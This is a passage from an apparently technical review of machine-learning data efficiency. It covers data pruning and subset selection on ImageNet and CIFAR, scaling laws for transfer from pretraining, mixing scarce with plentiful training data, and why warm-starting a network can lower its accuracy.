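| 10% | 52.3% | 12.9% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 56.8% |

A chosen 70% of ImageNet can match the accuracy of the full dataset, and a chosen half comes within a point of it. With a tenth of the images, the best selection recovers 7.7 of the 20.8 points that a random subset loses. Going by the random column, a chosen subset at each size below 70% does as well as a random one roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. More variety therefore helps, but the number of images still explains most of the loss in the smallest subsets.

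The two papers probably share one set of runs and so aren't independent evidence, because their figures for random subsets and six earlier methods agree to the decimal. DUAL and InfoMax also have identical scores at three of the five sizes, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The table also can't test exponential scaling, because every subset comes from a pool of the same size.

### Where selection loses to random choice

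Keeping only the hardest examples can work when enough data remains, but below that point it fails abruptly. On CIFAR-10, Cho and colleagues' EL2N subsets beat random ones by 2.0 points at 50% and 1.2 points at 30%, but lost by 13.6 points at 20% and 45 points at 10%. On CIFAR-100, the method was already worse than random at 50%. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws*, argue from theory and experiments that pruning by scores alone fails when 30% or less of the data remains.

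The hardest images include mislabelled photographs, ambiguous scenes and unusual views. A network trained on many of these and few ordinary ships doesn't learn what an ordinary ship looks like, although most ships in the test set are ordinary. Sorscher and colleagues' label-free score has the same problem because it also tends to select unusual images. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, training on the tenth of ImageNet selected by this score gave 20.5% accuracy, against 52.3% for a random tenth.

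DUAL avoids this in two ways. First, it scores each image as (1 − p) × s, where p is the average probability of the right class over several epochs and s is how much that probability varies. An image with p = 0.3 and s = 0.2 scores 0.14, while a probably mislabelled one with p = 0.02 and s = 0.01 scores about 0.01, and an easy one scores almost zero. Second, it draws images at random, with probabilities that depend on the score and shift towards easier images as the kept fraction shrinks.

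Most of the improvement comes from the random draw. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, it raised DUAL's accuracy from 55.0% to 87.1% and EL2N's from 38.7% to 87.0%, so the choice of difficulty score makes little difference once the subset contains enough easy images. This agrees with both the rule for scarce data and the argument for variety, since the draw brings back the common kinds of image that hard-only selection removes.

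Random choice does better in other comparisons. In *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), random subsets of 10% of ImageNet gave 51.2% accuracy, and five of the eight selection methods did worse. One of the five was D2 Pruning, which beat random choice by 3.3 points in the comparison by Cho and colleagues. The best method, which uses correlations between changes in loss, gave 53.8%. EL2N scored 45.2% there, against 12.9% in the table above, so implementation details matter a great deal. One possible cause is that some researchers kept the same number of images from every class and others did not.

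When the subset is very small, choosing its examples carefully greatly improves accuracy relative to random choice, but the networks are still too inaccurate to be useful. With 0.5% of ImageNet, about six images per class, random choice gave 4.0% test accuracy and the best selection method gave 7.2%.

The random baseline varies between papers. For a ResNet-18 trained on a random 10% of CIFAR-10, Tan and colleagues report 79.0%, while Cho and colleagues, who used smaller batches for their smallest subsets, report 83.7%. This 4.7-point difference is larger than DUAL's 3.4-point advantage over random selection at that size. A method can therefore appear to gain much more than it does if the random baseline uses a poor training recipe.

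### Removing bad examples

A subset can also do better than the full dataset if the discarded examples were harmful. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, proved formulas for the test error of a linear classifier that trains on a dataset, uses its own predictions to prune it, and trains again. In one example, the data forms two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, and a random 20% of the labels are wrong. Discarding the points that the classifier got wrong after training on the full dataset, then retraining on the rest, gave a lower test error than training once on the full dataset.

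This works even though the classifier is often mistaken. With the clouds as far apart as in this example, the best possible classifier gets 79% of points right. It would discard about a third of the data, and slightly more than half of the discarded points would have correct labels. But only about 6% of the remaining points would have wrong labels, down from 20% in the full dataset.

Cho and colleagues saw the same effect with images. After they gave 20% of CIFAR-100's training images wrong labels, subsets chosen by DUAL beat the full dataset even with 70% of the images removed. When they removed only 10%, nearly all the discarded images were mislabelled.

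Cui and Lu also describe a case with correct labels in which training only on points far from the boundary worked better than training on the full dataset. They warn that they kept the regularisation strength fixed. Stronger regularisation might have achieved the same result with all the data, and nobody has worked out how much of the advantage would remain after careful tuning.

### Finding a good subset that exists

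Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, ask a more basic question: if a dataset contains an excellent small subset, can any method find it? They constructed classification problems in which the answer is no. In these problems, training on everything gives almost no error, and so does training on the best subset of a given size, below a third of the data. But any method that sees only the n training examples and v separate validation examples must leave an error of at least

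[λ(1/3 − λ)² / 264] × n/(n + v)

on some of the problems, where λ is the fraction kept. This lower limit approaches zero only if the validation set is much larger than the training set.

The problems contain about as many rare kinds of example as there are training examples. The labels of these kinds depend on each other, so a learner can work out the label of a kind it has never seen from the labels of a few others. The test uses only some of the kinds, and the training data almost never reveals which. Someone who knew which kinds are tested could keep only the examples that determine their labels. Otherwise, a selection method has to preserve the information about every kind, and fewer than a third of the examples cannot contain all of it.

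The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it has little bearing on ImageNet. Its lower limit is at most about 0.002%, whatever fraction of the data is kept. When a tenth is kept, the construction uses 2³⁵ classes, or about 34 billion. Real failures of selection are thousands of times larger than the limit and need another explanation, such as the loss of ordinary examples.

Inane and colleagues instead aim for a faithful subset, meaning one that produces nearly the same networks as training on the full dataset. This similarity can be estimated without knowing the test data. Their algorithm starts from any subset and swaps examples whenever a swap brings the subset's gradients closer to those of the full dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it did about as well as existing methods. However, training on a faithful subset also reproduces the effects of the full dataset's faults, so this goal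 would rule out a subset that did better because it left out wrong labels.

### Generating the missing examples

Another way to choose data is to generate only what the network needs. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained image classifiers entirely on pictures from a text-to-image model:

1. Generate an initial set of images and train the classifier on it.
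2. When accuracy on a set of real images stops improving, generate more, steering the model towards pictures that leave the classifier unsure of the class.
3. Add these to the training set, continue training and repeat.

On 100 ImageNet classes, 400,000 images made this way matched the best result from 3 million images generated without steering, 7.5 times as many. On all 1,000 classes, 640,000 steered images beat 13 million unsteered ones, about 20 times as many. Runs on the same set of classes had the same number of updates, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

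As with real images, choosing generated images that are too difficult lowers accuracy. When the researchers generated up to 18 times as many images as they needed and kept those the classifier was least sure about, accuracy rose and then fell, probably because the most extreme images were misleading.

The savings are relative to other synthetic images, a weak baseline. The table compares accuracy on real photographs and on three out-of-distribution tests. The 64 million unsteered images come from an earlier study.

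| Training images | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions | Deliberately hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 64 million synthetic, unsteered | 54.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
| 9.1 million synthetic, steered | 55.1% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

Steering made the synthetic images much more efficient but hardly reduced the 28-point gap to real photographs. The synthetic images did better on sketches and art, perhaps because the generator had learned from many such pictures. The main reservation about this result is that the generator had already learned from a large collection of real images, even though the classifier was trained on none.

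### Scores from a network that has seen everything

The same reservation applies to most pruning results. To decide which tenth of ImageNet to keep, DUAL first trains a network for 60 epochs on all 1.28 million images. InfoMax and EL2N also use networks trained on the full dataset. The final network trains only on the kept images, but the choice of those images depends on information from the rest, so someone who had collected only 128,000 images could not have made the same choice. These experiments show that a network can do without many images once another network has been trained on them, but not that the images were never needed.

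Scoring the examples also takes computation, which offsets much of the saving. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues, 2025) found that, with two standard methods, scoring ImageNet and then training on the subset took longer than training once on the full dataset. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) reports that if scoring takes as much computation as one full training run, removing 25% of ImageNet saves that much back after three to four later runs. At that rate, pruning makes sense for a benchmark that thousands of researchers reuse, but not for a company that trains once.

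Some methods choose a subset without first training on the full dataset. Schmidt and colleagues train a network on a random 10–25% of the data, score only those examples, and estimate every other example's score from its nearest neighbours in the network's embeddings. Their subsets were slightly worse than those from full scoring but generally better than random ones. The method in *SubZeroCore* (2025) trains no network on the dataset before selecting, and was among the most accurate on ImageNet at every fraction from 10% to 50%. The label-free version of InfoMax uses embeddings from DINO, an existing image model, and beat random choice by 4.5 points with a tenth of ImageNet. But it relies on what DINO learned from other images, and all three methods still need the whole pool of images to choose from.

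Cui and Lu's analysis addresses the objection most directly, because it counts the labels used to train the scoring network toward the same budget. Their learner has many unlabelled examples but can label only some of them. It labels a random sample, trains a first classifier on it, uses that classifier to choose the remaining examples to label, and then trains on everything it has labelled. In most of the cases they plot, this did better than choosing all the examples at random.

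The error is lowest at an intermediate split. With too few random examples, the first classifier chooses badly, and with too many, little of the budget remains for chosen ones. The researchers found the same U-shaped error curve on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The error also peaked when the number of random examples was about equal to the number of weights, because the first classifier overfits there and chooses a biased set. This peak is a form of double descent in which the total number of training examples stays fixed.

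When data is scarce, the rule of keeping easy examples, those the scoring classifier is confident about, also depends on how good that classifier is. With a pool only as large as the number of weights, keeping easy examples beat keeping hard ones when a perfect classifier did the scoring, as Sorscher and colleagues had found. Keeping easy examples was consistently worse when the learner had to train its own scoring classifier. If that classifier is poor, training on the examples it finds easy mostly reinforces its mistakes. In at least one setting, a mixture of easy and hard examples worked better than either alone.

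### An experiment that could settle it

A good test would keep the same number of examples from pools of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, researchers could keep 5,000 images from pools of 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million, using generated images like those of Nakkiran and colleagues for the larger pools. If the number of training examples determines accuracy, accuracy should hardly change as the pool grows. If Sorscher and colleagues are right, accuracy should keep rising, and the best images to keep should shift from easy to hard.

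At each pool size, the researchers would compare three ways of choosing the 5,000 images: at random, with scores from a network trained on the whole pool, and in stages, with scores from networks trained only on the images already chosen. If the subsets chosen with whole-pool scores gave much higher test accuracy than the staged ones, most of the benefit of selection would come from training the scoring network on the discarded images. If the staged subsets also beat random ones by a wide margin, selection would help people whose labelled data is scarce.

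To compare the subsets fairly, researchers would have to tune the settings separately for each one, including the random one, and use the same number of updates, the same number of images per class and several random seeds. They would also have to report accuracy on rare kinds of image separately. Wilson and colleagues warn that pruning can remove rare examples that matter for safety, and average test accuracy would barely change.

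## Does pretraining make up for missing data?

Choosing a good subset usually requires a network that has already trained on the whole pool. Someone who has only a small dataset can instead take a network that has trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on their own examples (fine-tuning).

How much pretraining helps as the small dataset grows is less clear, because it could change the learning curve in at least three ways. It could be worth a fixed number of extra examples, which would flatten the curve for small datasets and hardly matter for large ones. It could multiply the effective number of examples, which would lower the whole curve. Or it could lower the error at first but make it fall more slowly as examples are added, so that a network trained from scratch (from random weights) eventually does better. The error rates in this table are invented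 and assume a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.3 (0.1 in the last column).

| Examples | From scratch | 9 million extra examples | Ten times the examples | Head start, slower learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39.8% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 12.6% |
| 1 million | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 million | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 100 million | 5.0% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 6.3% |

All three pretrained networks have 10% error at 1 million examples, so an experiment at that size alone could not tell them apart.

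### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. They defined the *effective data transferred* as the extra data that a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to match the pretrained one. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million tokens does as well as one trained from scratch on 10 million, the effective data transferred is 9 million tokens.

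They trained transformers to predict Python code. Some networks saw only Python, some first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, and some first trained on an equal mix of text and other programming languages. When Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results over four orders of magnitude in network size and three in fine-tuning data:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters), and N is the number of weights. After pretraining on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

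The exponent α shows which column of the table fits best. If α were 0, pretraining would be worth a fixed amount of data, and if α were 1, pretraining would multiply the data by a constant. With α at 0.18, ten times as much Python raises the transferred data by only 1.5 times, which is much closer to a fixed amount. After pretraining on the mix with other code, α was even lower, at 0.096.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues estimate a transfer of about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data. The formula gives about 470 times, or 140 million characters, so it is accurate only to within a factor of about two. With 3 million characters, it gives about 70 times. The pretraining text had 24 billion characters, so roughly 80 to 170 characters of text replaced one character of Python.

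Larger networks gain more from pretraining. Having ten times as many weights multiplies the transferred data by 2.4, about as much as having 100 times as much Python code would. When the amount of Python code was small and fixed, networks trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving.

Most of the benefit probably came from real transfer rather than from Python already in the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If Python in the text were the cause, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5 times, so the text probably contained much less Python than 0.3%.

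The law stops holding when there is a lot of Python data. With more than about 100 million characters of it, networks of about 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a network of that size needs. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pretraining here to bad starting weights. They had tuned their settings for training from scratch on text, and did not test whether better settings would remove the harm.

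### When training from scratch catches up

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning*, found a similar crossover with molecules. They pretrained a network to fill in hidden atoms in each molecule, then fine-tuned it on nine subsets of each of three molecular property datasets, ranging from 1% to 100% of the data. Compared with a network trained from scratch, the pretrained network started better but improved more slowly, with a smaller exponent. On PCBA, a dataset of laboratory test results, the network trained from scratch overtook it at about 40,000 molecules.

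A smaller exponent by itself is weak evidence of harm, since a network that starts with a higher score has less left to gain. The crossover is stronger evidence, but Chen and colleagues report it for only one of the three datasets. Two power laws with different exponents always cross somewhere, so the crossover matters in practice only if someone has enough data to reach it.

For language models, the crossover can require a very large amount of data. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) took a model with 2 billion weights that had trained on hundreds of languages and trained it further on one language at a time. In all eight languages they plotted, it at first beat a model trained from scratch, but the scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens. Across model sizes, the compute at the crossover grew as N^1.65, where N is the number of weights. Compute is 6 ×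 N × tokens, so the number of tokens at the crossover grows as N^0.65, and a network ten times larger would cross over after about 4.5 times as many tokens.

Longpre and colleagues do not settle the cause, and note that a different mix of languages or longer pretraining would move the crossover. Their runs in Hindi and Swahili already had to repeat text, so languages with scarce data may not have enough text to reach the crossover.

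Other recent studies also found large gains from pretraining when training data or updates were limited. *LightPFP* (2025) pretrained models to predict atomic energies and forces. These models outperformed models trained from scratch at every dataset size, and fine-tuning on 100 atomic structures worked almost as well as on 1,529. A large, fixed amount of transfer from pretraining would produce a similarly flat curve. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached 69.5% accuracy on a new shape-matching task after 1,000 updates and 77.7% after 5,000, while a model trained from scratch stayed at 0%.

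The benefit of pretraining can also shrink as fine-tuning continues on the same data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) pretrained very small language models on synthetic data and fine-tuned them on 10,000 Wikipedia documents. Pretraining gave larger models a bigger advantage over models without pretraining, but that advantage peaked sooner, after 1,000 updates for the largest model and 5,000 for the smallest. After the peak, the advantage shrank. Every model received the same amount of synthetic data, so the larger ones had less of it per weight.

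But pretraining can still help when data is plentiful. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify jets, sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They pretrained on 25.6 million simulated jets and fine-tuned on about 77 million others, without repeating any. Pretraining on varied jets gave a lower loss at all 12 network sizes, from 3,000 to 10.5 million weights, and helped the larger networks more.

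The variety of the pretraining data made a large difference in this experiment. Uslu and colleagues calculated how the best amount of fine-tuning data grows with compute. For networks trained from scratch, 100 times the compute called for about 9 times as many jets. The increase was almost the same after pretraining on only the most ordinary kind of jet, but it was about 36 times after pretraining on all 188 classes. These numbers describe how to divide compute between data and network size, so they are not learning-curve exponents. The varied jets also resembled the fine-tuning task more closely, and Uslu and colleagues did not separate the effect of this similarity from that of variety.

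### The transfer gap

Other researchers have fitted formulas in which pretraining lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. They started from three observations. Without pretraining, error follows a power law in the number of photographs, s. With unlimited photographs, error goes to its floor whatever the pretraining. With unlimited synthetic pictures, n, error levels off above the floor. The simplest formula that satisfies all three is

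error = δ · (γ + n^(−α)) · s^(−β)

where δ is a constant and the floor is taken as zero. The constant γ is the transfer gap, the part of the error that no amount of this pretraining removes. If the gap is large, generating more pictures is pointless, and one should change how they look instead.

The number of photographs enters only through s^(−β), so pretraining that halves the bracket reduces error as much as using 2^(1/β) times as many photographs, at every size. This matches the "ten times the examples" column and conflicts with the results of Hernandez and Chen. Mikami and colleagues plotted straight, roughly parallel lines for several fine-tuning sizes on ImageNet, but their main experiments used only 1% of each dataset, so they provide little evidence about larger sizes. The absolute gain from pretraining still shrinks as photographs are added, because pretraining cuts the error by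 a constant fraction and the error itself shrinks.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the same formula to text, adding a floor E for the loss. In 750 runs, he fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion weights on five datasets, starting from 15 different points in its pretraining. From his fitted values, one can calculate how much of the loss above the floor would disappear with unlimited further pretraining, or with ten times as much fine-tuning data.

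| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap | Removed by unlimited pretraining | Removed by ten times the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2% | 25% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 25% |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 18% | 31% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 2% | 41% |
| Recent maths papers | 0.17 | 20% | 13% |

For four of the five datasets, collecting more fine-tuning data would have helped more, because the model had already seen so much general text that most of the remaining loss came from the gap. The figures for maths papers are uncertain because the range of plausible gaps extends down to zero. The genome has a small gap despite being nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to DNA having little learnable structure, which a model soon learns.

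He used one network size and fine-tuning sets of only 10 to 1,100 tokens. On sets this small, a formula with a constant slope can fit well even if the slope changes on larger sets.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a third type of formula to image classifiers with 2.5 to 38 million weights. The formula adds separate error terms for pretraining data, network size and fine-tuning data. If it held everywhere, a given increase in pretraining data would lower the error by the same number of points, however many fine-tuning images were used. Mikami and colleagues argue that additive formulas suit networks with some layers frozen during fine-tuning, because the errors from pretraining then remain. If fine-tuning changes every weight, enough new data can correct those errors.

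The vision results are also hard to rely on. For CIFAR-10, the fitted exponent for pretraining data was 10.1, which would mean doubling the data cuts that error term about a thousandfold. More likely, the fit could not estimate the term at all. On the other three datasets, the exponents were 0.41 to 0.62 for pretraining data and 0.36 to 0.59 for fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining data matters most, but the networks had apparently pretrained on ImageNet, and one of the fine-tuning sets was a selection of ImageNet classes. The smallest pretraining set was 5% of the images, so the formula was never fitted to networks trained from scratch.

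Hernandez and colleagues' experiment is the best test of this question because it covers the widest range of fine-tuning dataset sizes and includes networks trained from scratch at every size. Its results suggest that pretraining helps greatly when the task has little data of its own, and helps less as that data grows.

### Mixing scarce data with plentiful data

A network can also train on a mixture of scarce and general data from the start, instead of pretraining on the general data and then fine-tuning on the scarce data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 language models this way. In the main experiments, the scarce data was 50 million to 1 billion unique tokens of German, and the plentiful data was English web text. The models never saw the same English text twice. They had 101 to 805 million weights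 and trained on about 100 tokens per weight.

If a share h of the training tokens is German, each unique German token appears

r = h · D_total / D_target

times, where D_total is the length of the run and D_target is the size of the German corpus. To predict the loss on German text, Sedova and colleagues add the two languages together as effective data:

D_eff = (1 − h) · D_total + τ · D_T

The first term is the number of English tokens. D_T is the number of German tokens after a discount for repetition, nearly the same discount that Muennighoff and colleagues used. The constant τ is the number of English tokens that one fresh German token is worth. The loss is E + A/D_eff^α + γh, where E is the floor, A and α are fitted constants, and γh is a penalty that grows with the German share.

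If a corpus loses 1 million effective German tokens, τ million more English tokens make up for them, provided the German share stays the same. The formula applies only if the model sees every German token at least once, so it doesn't show that unlimited English could replace all the German. The exchange rate τ also has to be fitted for each pair of sources.

When German text made up too much of the training data, repeating it first lowered the loss on new German text and then raised it sharply. The point at which the loss began to rise depended on the number of repetitions, r, and not on how the model had reached that number. A larger German corpus could therefore make up a larger share of the training data without causing this rise.

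The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training, up to 15–20. For 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for the smallest network and 1.9% for one with 539 million weights. Both shares amount to about 20 repetitions in runs of 100 tokens per weight. Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual advice of about four epochs on a single corpus, and suggest that a steady supply of fresh English acts as a regulariser. They probably overstate the contrast, since the best number of epochs in Chai and Xiong's single-corpus runs was often well above four.

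Like the older repetition formula, this one cannot reproduce the rise in loss that the researchers saw within a run. It is more useful for choosing the German share in advance. Shares chosen with it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, against 88% for a formula that counts repeated tokens as new. It predicted longer runs of the same network well (R² of 0.95 for German) but larger networks less well (0.65).

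Sedova and colleagues also tested whether loosening the quality filter on scarce data works better than repeating the data. They ranked web pages by quality and trained on either the top 1%, which gave 26 million tokens, or pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the wider band, so more text of slightly lower quality was better than many repetitions of the best text.

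Mixing only replaces missing data if data is in fact missing. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another, using as a target the loss that the single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens. If the second language had made no difference, the mixed model would have needed twice as many tokens in total. On average it needed 2.23 times as many when the two languages shared a script and 2.39 times when they did not. That is 12% and 20% more text in the target language than the single-language model needed, so with this much data the second language usually got in the way. (The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest.)

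### Why warm-starting on part of the same data is different

Pretraining and warm-starting are the same operation, since both continue from weights trained on earlier data. Fine-tuning a pretrained network usually gives higher accuracy than training from scratch when data is scarce, but Ash and Adams found that training first on half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy. They attribute the difference to the size of the second dataset, which is small in the cases where pretraining succeeds and was large in their experiment.

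Effective data transferred puts the two results on one scale. A power law drawn through the errors of Ash and Adams's two ordinary ResNet runs, on half of the images and on all of them, reaches the warm start's error at about 70% of the images. The warm-started network had trained on all the images but did only as well as a cold-started one would have done with 70% of them, so its effective data transferred was negative. (A line through two points gives only a rough figure.)

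Whether training on one dataset before another raises or lowers test accuracy depends on what the first dataset adds. In a warm start, the second dataset contains the first, so a network trained from scratch on the second gets all the same information. The first phase therefore adds nothing, and any harm it does to the starting weights is a net loss. In pretraining, the first dataset is usually much larger and more varied than the second and covers things the second lacks. This benefit can outweigh the harm, but it shrinks as the second dataset grows and covers more of the same things.

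Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on one image dataset until it stopped improving, then continued training it on varying fractions of a different one. The pretrained network was often better than one trained from a random start when the fraction was small, but beyond some crossover point the random start was frequently better. When the two datasets were very different, the random start was sometimes better at every size. Ash and Adams could not predict the crossover point because it depended on both the network and the data. With one setting of shrink and perturb, the network did at least as well as the better of the pretrained and random starts at each size.

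In *OCT Data is All You Need* (2025), the pretraining data may have been too different from the retinal scans for pretraining to help much. A vision transformer trained from scratch on about 400 scans reached 60.4% accuracy, and a pretrained one reached 57.4%. With more than 2,000 scans, both reached about 90–91%. The differences are small, but pretraining should have helped most with 400 scans, and it helped only in the early epochs.

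A large pretraining dataset is not enough if it lacks variety. Uslu and colleagues found that pretraining on narrow data lowered the loss but changed the scaling very little. Behnia and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on varied data barely helped transformers first trained on low-diversity data.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model setup that falls between pretraining and warm-starting. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its weights, and trained the rest on 50 billion new tokens from the same source. For comparison, they trained networks of the same reduced size from random weights, on either those 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

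| How they removed weights | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pretrained, then 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

The figures are average accuracies on eight question-answering and reasoning tests. The pretrained networks were clearly more accurate than networks trained from scratch on only 50 billion tokens. When the scratch networks also had 250 billion tokens, neither approach was consistently better, and the pretrained networks were more accurate for five of the eight ways of removing weights that the researchers tried. So here a first phase on four-fifths of the data did no consistent harm, perhaps because that phase was so large. This is not a pure test of warm-starting, because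 the first network was larger than the final one and the second phase did not include the earlier text.

Long pretraining may also make a network harder to change. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining on general web text can lower performance after fine-tuning, and relates this to loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports loss of plasticity in language models with more than 100 million weights, even when the mix of training text never changed. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. If this holds at larger scales, some of the harm from warm-starting comes from long training itself, and a varied first dataset would not prevent it.

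### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary the pretraining set and the target set independently. The target set could be 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the pretraining set would range from a tenth to 100 times that size. Where possible, each pretraining set would come in three versions: images also in the target set, the same number of new images from the same source, and the same number from a more varied source. The new images could be generated, like those of Nakkiran and colleagues. At every size, the researchers would tune the settings separately for pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, which neither Hernandez nor Chen did, and record the effective data transferred, including negative values.

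If pretraining is worth a fixed amount of data, the transferred data would stay about constant as the second dataset grows. If it multiplies the data, the transferred data would grow in proportion to the second dataset. If ossification is real, the transferred data would fall below zero when the second dataset is large and stay there after tuning. Comparing equal numbers of repeated and fresh images would test the account of warm-starting. If fresh images helped and repeated ones hurt, the harm would depend on whether the first dataset adds information. If both hurt, continuing from trained weights would be harmful in itself, and pretraining would work only when the first dataset is large or varied enough to make up for that harm.

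## Does the warm-start loss come from scarce data or from the training schedule?

Ash and Adams found that a network trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it can end up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start, even though both see every image. They did not establish why, and researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network memorises the first half, which leaves too few unfitted images to learn from later. Another is that by the second phase its updates have become too small to change what it learned in the first. Some researchers instead think the accuracy loss occurs only with very simple training recipes, not standard ones.

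Existing remedies don't show whether the warm-start loss comes from scarce data or from the training schedule. Shrink and perturb lets memorised images affect training again, but it also makes the weights smaller, so each update changes them relatively more. It should therefore work whether the problem is memorised images or small updates.

### Memorised images

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *DASH*, built a simplified model of training to explain the loss. Each image contains features, which recur in other images of its class (a cat's face), and noise, which belongs to that image alone (the grass behind the cat). A network can lower its training loss by learning features or by memorising noise. The noise in one image pulls on the weights harder than a feature does, but the pull of a feature adds up over all the images that share it. In the model, training therefore works as follows:

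1. For each feature that the network has not learned, count the images that contain it and that the network has not yet fitted.
2. If the highest count is at least a threshold γ, the network learns that feature.
3. The network has fitted an image once it knows at least τ of the image's features. That image then has almost no loss and stops affecting training.
4. When no remaining feature reaches the threshold, the network memorises the noise in all the images it has not fitted.

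On a new image, the network answers correctly if it knows at least τ of the features and otherwise guesses.

Suppose a network learns a feature only if at least 100 unfitted images share it, and each half of the dataset has 60 images that can be fitted only by learning that feature or memorising them. A cold-started network trains on all 120 unfitted images at once and learns the feature. A warm-started network trains first on only 60, so it memorises them. When the second half arrives, those 60 images have almost no loss, so only the 60 new ones count towards the threshold. The network never learns the feature, even though it has trained on all 120 images.

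Shin and colleagues proved a general version of this for data that arrives in equal parts with the same mix of features in each. The warm-started network is never more accurate than the cold-started one at any stage, and it is less accurate once the number of parts exceeds γ/m, where m is the largest number of unfitted images in one part that share an unlearned feature. In the example, γ/m is 100/60, or about 1.7, so two parts are enough. The warm start always needs less training, which they measure by the number of unfitted images at the start of each stage. They also proved that an ideal network, which kept its learned features and forgot only the memorised noise, would match the cold start's accuracy with less training.

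Under this model, a short first phase should be harmless, because a network learns shared features before it starts to memorise. Shin and colleagues tested this with an MLP and a ResNet-18 on two halves of CIFAR-10. The first phase did not lower the final accuracy if it stopped before the network got about 50% of the first half right. Training longer on that half clearly lowered it. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 30 epochs on half the images did no harm, but the harm grew beyond 50 epochs.

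This seems to conflict with Ash and Adams's earlier result that even a few epochs on half the images did harm. When a reviewer asked whether the network was simply overfitting the first half, Ash and Adams said no, because partly trained networks also showed a gap. But they saved copies only every five epochs, and a ResNet-18 can fit half of CIFAR-10 within about ten epochs. Their earliest copy may already have passed the 50% mark, so both results could be right.

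Experiments with wrong labels also give the model some support. Shin and colleagues cite Igl and colleagues, who found that training first on random labels, and then on the corrected ones, gave better accuracy than training first on a small, correctly labelled subset. Their explanation is that correcting a label makes the memorised answer wrong, so the image has a large loss again and the network can learn from it. The results of Lee and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet also support the model. Training first on all the images with half the labels random did less harm than training first on a correctly labelled tenth of them. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equal harm.

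However, the model does badly when the two phases are unequal. Its theorem covers only equal parts, but one can apply the same rule to other splits. This table uses a threshold of 100 and a feature that 120 images share.

| Size of first subset | Images with the feature in the first phase | Unfitted images with it in the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 108 | Learns it in the second phase |
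| 50% | 60 | 60 | Never learns it |
| 90% | 108 | 12 | Learns it in the first phase |

By this rule, a warm start on half the data loses the features shared by 100 to 199 images, while a warm start on a tenth loses only those shared by 100 to 111. Starting on half should therefore do the most harm. Instead, the smallest subsets did the most harm in Ash and Adams's experiments and, with correct labels, in Lee and colleagues'. Memorisation may still contribute, but counting unfitted images does not explain why very small subsets are so damaging.

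The model also implies that if every part has the same mix, a warm-started network learns no new features after the first part. But real warm-started networks do improve. For example, Ash and Adams's ResNet on CIFAR-10 gained 3.9 points from the second half of the images.

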